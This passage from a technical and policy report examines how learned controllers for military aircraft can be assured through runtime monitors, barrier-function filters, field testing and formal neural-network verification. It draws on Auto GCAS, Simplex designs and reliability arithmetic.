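In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a lift of five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels about 1 g of this, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. At constant speed the path is roughly part of a circle with radius

r = v² / 4g = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m,

and the height lost before the aircraft flies level is

r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 m.

The total is about 350 m, so the switch must act by that height plus a margin for error.

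The required height varies widely with the circumstances. At 60 degrees nose down, the aircraft would need roughly 1,000 m. If it could pull only 4 g, the 30-degree dive would take about 70 m more, and another half second of delay would add about 60 m. The aircraft also covers about a kilometre over the ground during the recovery, so a slope that rises 100 m over that distance adds 100 m to the required height. A monitor with a fixed minimum height would therefore interrupt a great deal of safe flying if the height were set for the steepest dives, and would act too late in a steep dive if it were set for shallow ones.

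### Filters that adjust the command

A switch either accepts the network's command or discards it. A filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one that the network gave. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters for systems whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is how the state would change with no command and g is the effect of the command u. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. If u_des is the command that the network wants, the filter picks the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² while satisfying

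∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is the control barrier function condition. The first term is the rate at which h changes under the command. In the second term, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Under this condition, h may shrink quickly while the vehicle is far from the edge, must shrink more slowly as it gets closer, and may not shrink at all on the edge. A vehicle that starts inside the set and obeys the condition therefore never leaves it.

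For a car approaching a wall, let d be the distance, v the speed and a the strongest braking available. The car can stop in time if v² ≤ 2ad, so engineers can use h = 2ad − v². With u as the acceleration towards the wall and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ h/(4v) − a. The table shows how a filter and a switch respond to a command to hold 20 m/s when the car can brake at up to 5 m/s². It ignores delays, and each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 m/s.

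| Distance to wall | h | Filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 600 | Passes the command | Passes the command |
| 60 m | 200 | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | Passes the command |
| 40 m | 0 | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. Engineers can adjust this through the function α, with a steeper function giving a later and more abrupt response. The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots anyone can program over the internet, uses a filter of this kind because its staff could not realistically verify every program that visitors submit. The filter changes commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions between robots.

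The hard part is finding h. In every state in the set, the vehicle must have at least one available command that satisfies the condition, which is difficult to ensure for a complex vehicle with limited controls. Height above the ground would not work as h on its own, because a command first changes the aircraft's acceleration and affects its height only later. To allow for gusts and other disturbances, engineers can require the condition to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anything stronger.

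### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and performs a 5 g pull-up.

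In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and supporters of run-time bounding hope that a monitor can likewise guard against a network's errors whatever their cause.

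Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The recovery must not start during aerial refuelling, for example, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. This order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

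The developers therefore had to define an unnecessary activation. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The researchers measured how much time remained at that point before the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as unnecessary.

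In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 190 m in 1.5 seconds. The switch can act anywhere between about 350 m and 540 m without bothering an alert pilot, and the whole margin for error must fit within that range. A pull-up of 4 g instead of 5 and an extra half second of delay would together use up about 130 m of it. Low-level flying leaves even less room, so pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives weaker protection.

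Auto GCAS is weaker evidence for a learned controller than it may seem. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98% reliable. If that figure means that it prevents 98% of imminent collisions, it is a great help to pilots, who very rarely need it. But a learned controller that needed rescuing once every 1,000 flight hours would crash once every 50,000 hours, because the system would fail in one rescue out of 50. To meet the civil limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the system could fail only once in a million rescues. The network's own reliability therefore matters unless the protection is close to perfect. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

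### Learned controllers in flight and in training

The US Air Force has flown learned agents on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight-control software. In 2023 the agents manoeuvred at close range against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take control from the agents, so people served as both monitor and backup. Such flights let engineers test an unproven controller on a real aircraft, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the main practical benefits of runtime assurance. The flights do not show that an automatic monitor could replace the safety pilots.

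Engineers can also use runtime assurance while an agent is learning. In reinforcement learning, a numerical reward guides the agent. Engineers can subtract reward for dangerous behaviour, but the right penalty is hard to choose, and penalties do not guarantee that the trained agent will behave safely. They can instead place a filter between the agent and the vehicle to stop dangerous commands from taking effect, which makes it possible to train on real hardware.

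Hobbs and colleagues regard the best way to include a filter in training as an open question. An agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it. For example, it might not learn to avoid steep dives because the filter always pulls it out of them, and it could then be dangerous if the filter failed or engineers replaced it with a different one. An agent trained without a filter has a stronger incentive to learn caution, but it first encounters the filter's corrections in use and may respond badly to them. To find out what an agent has learned, developers would need to test it with the filter both on and off.

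### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Safety standards have traditionally kept unverified learned outputs out of the monitor, because a single error could otherwise affect both the network and the protection against it. As a result, the monitor has little information about its surroundings and intervenes too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, examines which learned outputs a monitor could use without weakening its guarantee.

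The first example is a driverless car with a learned obstacle detector and a conventional one that monitors it. The conventional detector uses laser measurements and always detects any obstacle whose height y is at least kx + b, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this, engineers can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the conventional detector has no information about lanes, so the car also brakes hard for objects beside its path.

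In the new design, the monitor receives the lane boundaries from the learned system. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues model how faults spread between functions and prove that the monitor may use an output that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the obstacle detector is the only part that fails, the car still avoids the collision. The monitor may not use an output that the obstacle detector also relies on, such as preprocessed sensor data, because a fault there could affect both.

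The researchers tested the design in simulation, with ten runs for each setting, and made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car without a monitor crashed every time, while both monitored versions stopped safely. When it was in a neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in one run out of ten with the older monitor and in seven with the new one, which had no collisions. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the route planner the obstacles that the learned detector had missed. The planner could then steer around them instead of making an emergency stop, and the car finished in 29 of 39 runs.

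The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the obstacles do not move and the lane detector is correct. The last assumption is the most doubtful because, in the simulated car, a single learned system produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data. Fog or camouflage might therefore cause errors in both, and a misplaced lane boundary could then lead the monitor to classify an obstacle straight ahead as harmless.

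Bansal and colleagues place such double failures outside the guarantee of both designs, but their formulas show that the new design is riskier than the older one when they occur. Suppose that both learned outputs are wrong and that each path in the model has a 50% chance of passing a fault on. The chance of a dangerous outcome is then 75% without a monitor, 50% with the older monitor and 62.5% with the new one. That added risk may be reasonable on a motorway, but it is harder to accept in a military vehicle, because an enemy is trying to cause both errors at once.

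### What developers must still assure

Runtime assurance reduces but does not remove the need for development assurance. Safety now depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup function, so developers must assure them to the level the hazard requires.

For the monitor, this means checking both its rules and its code. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot generates C code from an engineer's description of the monitor in a specialised language. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built a second tool that proves, for each monitor, that the code gives the same outputs as the description. While testing this tool, they found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors and incorrect code. In one case, the generated code for a function that returns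 the sign of a number gave 1 for an input of 0, instead of 0. The Copilot developers have since fixed these bugs. The proof does not show that the description itself is right, so if the engineer leaves out the minimum clearance above trees, the code will leave it out too.

Developers must also keep the parts separate. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the code that connects the two. The simple component must also run on time. If the network and the monitor share a processor, the network could take up all the computing time and prevent the monitor from running when the aircraft needs it.

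The backup function has to work from every state in which the switch might activate it, including steep banks and low speeds. Hobbs and colleagues describe one way to relax this requirement. The backup may itself be a neural network if a monitor checks each recovery path it proposes and the system stores the last path that passed. If the backup then fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the stored one. Developers must then prove that the check is sound and that the aircraft can follow the path, instead of proving the backup itself.

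The monitor's predictions also depend on models of the aircraft and the terrain. A simulated recovery at 5 g is misleading if heavy weapons limit the aircraft to 4 g. The terrain data must be accurate enough to prevent collisions without causing needless pull-ups. The monitor also needs correct sensor readings. If the navigation system reported the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so separate checks look for failed subsystems. All of this assumes that the monitor can measure the hazard and that the backup can reach a safe state. These conditions are harder to meet for the target detector's errors than for a dive.

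The switch is more complicated when there are several hazards at once. When the imaginary aircraft descends to avoid an airliner, the ground monitor may command a pull-up that takes it back towards the airliner. Engineers can build one integrated system that chooses a manoeuvre to avoid both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues report that this greatly increases cost and development time. Engineers can instead keep separate monitors and deal with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. Separate monitors are easier to verify individually, but the rule for choosing between them needs much closer scrutiny, and the aircraft may cross one safety boundary to avoid crossing another.

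## The case for relying on tests and field performance

Development assurance depends on predicting the conditions the network will meet, and runtime assurance depends on predicting the hazards the monitor must catch. Developers can get either prediction wrong. Advocates of field performance would instead give aircraft to the people who will use them, test them under the hardest realistic conditions they can arrange, then buy more of the designs that work and drop the rest.

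The camouflaged anti-aircraft batteries in the European Defence Agency's scenario show why relying on tests and field performance appeals to military users. The detector's data records could be complete and accurate but describe the batteries as they looked last year. A monitor that predicts collisions with terrain would not react to a missed battery. A squadron training against an opponent that hides its launchers could notice the misses within days, and the developers could then start collecting new images.

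Delay also leads to more deaths in war than it usually does in civil aviation. Airline passengers can keep flying on older aircraft that are already very safe while a regulator holds back a new system for two years. But if a defence ministry holds back the imaginary combat aircraft during a war, pilots keep flying the missions it could have taken over, and some of them die. On this view, anyone who asks for another year of evidence should count those deaths as well as the ones the evidence might prevent.

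### American fielding policy

The leadership of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, now holds this position. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

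The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles in certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements not set by an act of Congress. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called barriers in testing "operational risks" and promised to blow them up.

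The strategy still includes testing, but much of it would happen in use. Operators would try a new capability, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Officials would then base future funding mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. However, usage is weak evidence of safety. Staff officers may use the mission planner every day because it saves them hours, even if some of its fuel figures are wrong.

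The same approach shapes Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he concluded from Ukraine that a force needs a system built to adapt more than it needs any one type of drone. In a letter dated 19 October, which MeriTalk quotes, project leaders Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that the department will expand or cut systems based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat, and that no new system will be "declared ready on paper". They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (The Ritz Herald, *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*). The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up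 Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by early December the leaders had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command.

Relying on test performance makes the independence of the testers important. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, West and Strasiser's office is expected to handle technology development and developmental testing, in which engineers check a system against its specification. A joint task force would handle training, deployment and operational testing, in which troops try the system under realistic conditions. Both organisations would be judging systems that they are trying to field quickly. A Senate bill would likewise give a proposed robotics command its own operational test authority. Such testers would know the mission well, but they would have less reason than an outside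 body to report a result that stops a programme.

### The testing rules already in place

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing, before a weapon is fielded. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also show that it completes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stops or asks the operator for further input. Senior officials review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

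For the imaginary aircraft's detector, these rules would mean testing it in flight against decoys and hidden launchers, as well as on stored images. The field-performance position is partly old policy, since the directive already treats realistic tests as essential. But the directive puts those tests before fielding, while the 2026 strategy moves more of the learning to after fielding.

Officials said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. In July, Tan (2026) still argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that its definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether a revision has followed. The directive is department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive its testing requirements, although the January memorandum never mentions the directive.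 The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires before full production of major weapon programmes, but many cheap drone programmes are too small to count as major.

Other doctrine is moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles revised in April 2026. Under these principles, AI would initiate actions while people monitor it. The principles also suggest that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If that changes, testers will have to find errors that an operator might have caught.

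The department's own testing specialists are cautious about what tests can show. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published eleven months before the strategy, states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, the number of possible situations is enormous, and the output depends in complex ways on the training data. Developers also change their systems often. All this makes it hard to generalise from test results to untested situations.

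The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers from the start. Testers who join the detector project while engineers are writing its requirements can object that "finds camouflaged vehicles" can't be measured, and ask which camouflage, at what range and how often. They can also check the training data and influence how commanders plan to use the detector. If they join at the end, they can only report that it misses vehicles under nets, and fixing that then requires new images and retraining.

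The guidebook also recommends formal methods, such as the proofs used on the ACAS Xu networks, as a complement to physical tests. The tests are still necessary because a flight can reveal that a proof covered the wrong region. The first release leaves fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later editions, so it is less useful for the mission planner than for the detector.

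The guidebook and the strategy agree more than the word "blockers" suggests. Both recommend continuous testing over a single examination at the end, and early feedback from users. Slow testing is also a problem. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The auditors partly attributed the department's failure to develop weapons rapidly to difficulties in test and evaluation. On the T-7A training aircraft, for example, Air Force officials struggled to get data in time and to transfer large files. Better data access would shorten that delay without removing any tests.

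### What officials reported about ten AI projects

A GAO report of 14 October 2026 gives a rare view of how the department's projects follow its guidance. The auditors surveyed officials about ten selected uses of AI, out of more than 300 projects, including systems that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

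Competent teams should identify risks, so the six projects that did may be a better sign than the other four. An answer of "don't know" also differs from "no", and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding instructions. The sample was only ten selected projects, so it does not show that three-tenths of all the department's AI projects have the same gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that a majority had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets and set up oversight.

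Still, the three answers matter a great deal for a policy based on field performance. Hours of use are evidence only if somebody records what happened, including the errors that did no harm. If the detector marks a bus as a launcher and the operator rejects the target, the developers learn of the error only if a log of the rejection reaches them. Without monitoring, a thousand missions with no reported errors could mean either that the detector made none or that nobody recorded them.

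The department also has few people to help projects with this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. A council for sharing problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing gap, but a GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October.

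### How many hours a clean record takes

Suppose the department did record every failure. The next difficulty is the number of hours it would need. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with a failure rate of p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

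e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

The table applies this to the limits in the civil severity classes, used here only as a scale. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Civil class with this limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | about 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 10 years |
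| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

A single failure during testing raises the total hours needed for a limit of 10⁻⁵ from 300,000 to about 474,000. If the developers retrain the network to correct the fault, the earlier hours may no longer count, because they were logged on a different network.

Encounters are a better unit than hours for testing the detector. To show that it marks fewer than one bus in 1,000 as a launcher, testers need about 3,000 buses with no such error. The encounters must also be independent. A video of one bus may contain 3,000 frames, but they share the same paint, light and background, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

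Competitions can compare systems on things that happen often, such as finding targets, but they provide little evidence about rare fatal mistakes. Suppose two detectors each face 50 hidden launchers, and one finds 45 while the other finds 30. Equally good detectors would rarely differ that much by chance, so the organisers can choose the first with some confidence. But if that detector is also shown 50 buses and marks none of them, the same formula only rules out an error rate above about 6%. If the competition scores only the launchers found, a team could even improve its score by lowering its detector's threshold, although the detector would then mark more buses.

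Fast deployment further limits the evidence from testing. The Department of War wants users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If a headquarters tests a new mission planner on 20 plans a day for all 30 days, and careful reviewers find no dangerous errors in the 600 plans, they can claim an error rate below one in 200.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. They also argued against trying to get around the problem by running separately developed versions side by side and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose each of two networks gives a wrong answer in one encounter out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one encounter out of 100 million. But if fog or some other shared cause makes the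 second network fail in 1% of the cases where the first one fails, both are wrong in one encounter out of a million, a hundred times as often. To confirm the one-in-100-million rate directly, testers would still need about 300 million encounters.

This objection applies only partly to runtime assurance, because the proof for its monitor does not depend on how often the network fails. But the objection still applies to any claim that the proof's assumptions, such as working sensors, almost never fail.

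Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, published a related argument in the same year. They considered what a clean record should lead a reasonable observer to expect. If the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another s hours is

P(survives s more hours) = t / (t + s).

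After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has about a 99% chance of completing a further 10-hour mission without one, but only a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 hours. A failure-free record therefore supports confident predictions only about periods much shorter than the record, whereas an air force wants to predict reliability over the lifetime of a whole fleet.

### When the enemy differs from the test

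All these calculations assume that the tests resemble later use. In Pai's formula, the failure rate depends on the mix of situations, so a change in that mix can raise it sharply.

Suppose the detector makes an error on 0.1% of objects over farmland and 10% over snow. In tests where 1% of the objects are in snow, its overall error rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%.

If half the objects are in snow during a winter campaign, the rate is

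0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5%.

The network makes errors 25 times as often, even though it has not changed. More testing over the original mix would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. An enemy who discovered the weakness could exploit it in any season by spreading white sheets over its launchers. Every copy of a network has the same weakness, so this would work against the whole fleet at once.

Exercises reduce this problem, since an opposing team can invent camouflage and decoys that the developers never considered. But the team can use only the tricks that it thinks of and that safety rules permit. Combat removes those limits, which is the best reason to count it as evidence. Combat data are incomplete, however. A launcher that the detector misses may never appear in any record, and a strike on a bus that it labels a launcher may count as a success until someone inspects the wreck.

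### Simulation, prior evidence and the risks of war

Supporters of field performance have several answers to the arithmetic. Simulation seems an easy one, because computers can supply the hours. If 10,000 processors each simulate flight at 1,000 times real speed, they complete 3 billion simulated hours in 300 real hours, or less than two weeks. The strategy includes a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation for this sort of rapid learning.

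But the results hold only for the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out aircraft that do not broadcast their position, billions of simulated hours will never test the collision-avoidance network against one. Engineers would need more real flights than they can conduct to show that such omissions cause less than one accident in a billion hours. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving their absence. Engineers can simulate thousands of near-collisions that would take decades to occur by chance, then check the worst ones in flight.

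Other evidence can also make a short test count for more. Suppose reviewers have studied the network's requirements, data and proofs. They are 90% confident that it fails once in a billion hours, and think there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 10,000 hours. The fleet then flies 30,000 hours in a year without a failure. A flawed network would have only about a 5% chance of doing this. Updating the reviewers' estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.5%.

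If the possible flaw would instead cause one failure in 10 million hours, almost any network with that flaw would also get through the year without failing, so the chance of a flaw stays at practically 10%. The year of flying can expose a high failure rate but cannot distinguish a low rate from an extremely low one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, for software in general, an observer who ends up confident of an extremely low failure rate must have had most of that confidence before the test. In practice, that prior confidence would have to come from development assurance or from the architecture, which advocates of field performance wanted to rely on less.

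The best answer is that armed forces at war do not need a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose that the imaginary aircraft would replace crewed missions on which one pilot dies per 1,000 flight hours, and that the fleet would fly 5,000 hours a month in wartime. Five pilots would then die during each month of delay. Testers could rule out a flaw that kills one person per 500 hours by flying 1,500 hours without a death, which would take the fleet nine days. That test is worthwhile because the flaw would kill ten people a month. Ruling out a flaw that kills one person per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours, or six months, during which 30 pilots would die on crewed missions. The flaw would take five years to kill that many people.

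On these figures, the department would be right to require the nine-day test and refuse the six-month one. The calculation supports early fielding after a short, demanding trial, provided that the trial resembles combat and someone keeps counting failures after fielding.

The calculation also treats all deaths as interchangeable. Unlike the pilots, the people on a bus do not belong to the force that accepts the risk, and the law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets however many pilots a new weapon saves. The wartime allowance also does not cover every function equally. The detector's errors occur mostly in combat, where delay does the most harm. The collision-avoidance network must also work on peacetime training flights near airliners, where a wrong descent could kill hundreds of passengers and waiting another year would lead to few or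 no deaths.

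## Whether development assurance can scale to large models

A clean test record supports confidence in a very low failure rate only if evidence from development already justified most of that confidence. Developers can gather such evidence for the imaginary aircraft's collision-avoidance network, because it is small and a table defines its correct answers. Sceptics argue that developers cannot do the same for the language model that drafts mission plans. The task has no complete specification, there are too many possible inputs to cover, and methods of mathematical proof do not scale to networks of this size. Nobody outside the supplier can trace the training data, and the remaining evidence does not put a limit on how often rare failures occur. Supporters of development assurance have a reply to each point, but most of their replies depend on narrowing the function the model performs.

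### Specifying an open-ended task

Verification needs a statement of what the function must do. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers and chooses one of five advisories, so its designers could define the right answer in advance. A staff officer might ask the planner for a reconnaissance route that avoids the air defences and brings the aircraft home before dusk. A good plan would also avoid yesterday's track, stay clear of a hospital and leave room for a neighbouring unit's flights, none of which the officer had mentioned. Developers could add these points to the requirements, but the next request would raise others.

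Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues largely accept this in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and some new robots. The researchers write that the behaviour of systems using them "cannot be completely specified or analysed at the model level". They would instead specify the parts around the model and limit what the model may do.

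Developers could specify three forbidden outcomes for the planner: a leg of the route that enters listed airspace, a landing with less than 600 kg of fuel, and a turn or climb beyond the aircraft's limits. A short program can check for each one. If the aircraft takes off with 3,000 kg of fuel and burns 2 kg per kilometre, a route of 1,150 km leaves 700 kg and passes the fuel check, while one of 1,250 km leaves 500 kg and fails.

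Such rules exclude some bad plans but do not define a good one. An empty plan, for example, breaks none of them. Once a program checks every plan against the rules, safety depends more on that program and its map of forbidden airspace than on the language model. Assuring the program and map is useful, but it does not assure the model.

For the target detector, Zheng and colleagues would write a contract that pairs assumptions with expected properties. The assumptions might be daylight and a height between 500 and 3,000 metres, and the expected property might be that the detector finds 95% of trucks under those conditions. Outside them, the detector should report "unknown". The contract gives testers something definite to check, but the researchers point out that it is not itself a guarantee, and it still relies on labelled pictures to define a truck.

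### Covering the inputs

Suppose each of the five ACAS Xu inputs can take 100 values. That makes 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations, and a computer that evaluates a million per second would get through them in less than three hours. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

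No amount of computing could test a model on every possible text of 1,000 tokens. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only 50 tokens could plausibly come next at each position, about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts would remain after excluding the gibberish.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself rule out verification, however, because one proof can cover a whole region of inputs. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 brightness values. If every value may move up or down by as many as eight steps, one picture has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, variants. Verification tools have proved for many such pictures that a network classifies every variant correctly.

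*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on the classifiers that screen text for language models, argues that a main reason formal verification is hard to extend to language is that text has no useful notion of closeness. A slightly brighter photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so engineers can require the same answer for every image close to the original. In text, adding the single word "not" to an order can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

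The usual reply is to restrict the inputs. Instead of typing a request, the officer could fill in a form with 500 possible destinations, 10 bases, 8 equipment loads, 24 departure hours, 5 weather classes and 4 threat levels, which gives 19.2 million combinations. If each plan takes ten seconds and 100 copies of the model run in parallel, developers could generate a plan for every combination in about 22 days. They would need to fix the model's settings so that it gives the same answer each time.

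They would still need an automatic way to judge 19.2 million plans. If they had one, they could store the approved plans in a table and leave the language model on the ground, which is close to how the Safety Net handles collision avoidance. Adding a free-text box for "other considerations" would bring back the original problem, and the ability to handle such text is a large part of the reason for using a language model.

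### What a verifier proves

The verification tools work best on ReLU networks. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, as in the Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu. The verifier must either prove that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second or find a counterexample, which the engineer can run through the network to confirm the fault.

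Verification is difficult because each neuron can be either "on", passing its input through, or "off", giving zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can check it quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, although most of them cannot occur.

Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex solver, showed in 2017 that this difficulty is general. The exact problem is NP-complete. If someone supplies the on-off pattern that leads to a forbidden output, a computer can confirm it quickly, but the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

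A 3-SAT puzzle lists clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy all of them at once. An engineer can turn any such puzzle into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output can rule out half-true values. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause neuron and every one of these expressions zero. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast as well.

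To save time, most verifiers calculate a region that contains all the network's outputs but may also include outputs the network can't produce. If the region contains no forbidden outputs, the network can't produce any, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. If the region does contain forbidden outputs, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce them.

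A tiny network shows the trade-off. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y equal to their sum. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5, which the network meets because the true maximum of y is 1.

| Method | Calculation | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Each neuron can reach 1, so the sum can reach 2 | 2 | Undecided |
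| Linear bounds | The neurons are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, so x cancels in the sum | 1 | Proved |
| Splitting | Negative and positive x are separate cases, with one neuron off in each | 1 | Proved, with twice as many cases |

Interval bounds are fast to compute but don't account for both neurons depending on the same x. Linear bounds do, but they take more computation. In a larger network, linear bounds are no longer exact, because every neuron that might be either on or off adds some error, and the errors build up from layer to layer. The verifier can remove these errors by splitting the problem into cases, but each split may double the number of cases. The leading tools use linear bounds first and split only where they must.

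### What the verification competition found

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. They generally allowed six hours for each set of questions, divided among the questions in the set. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result.

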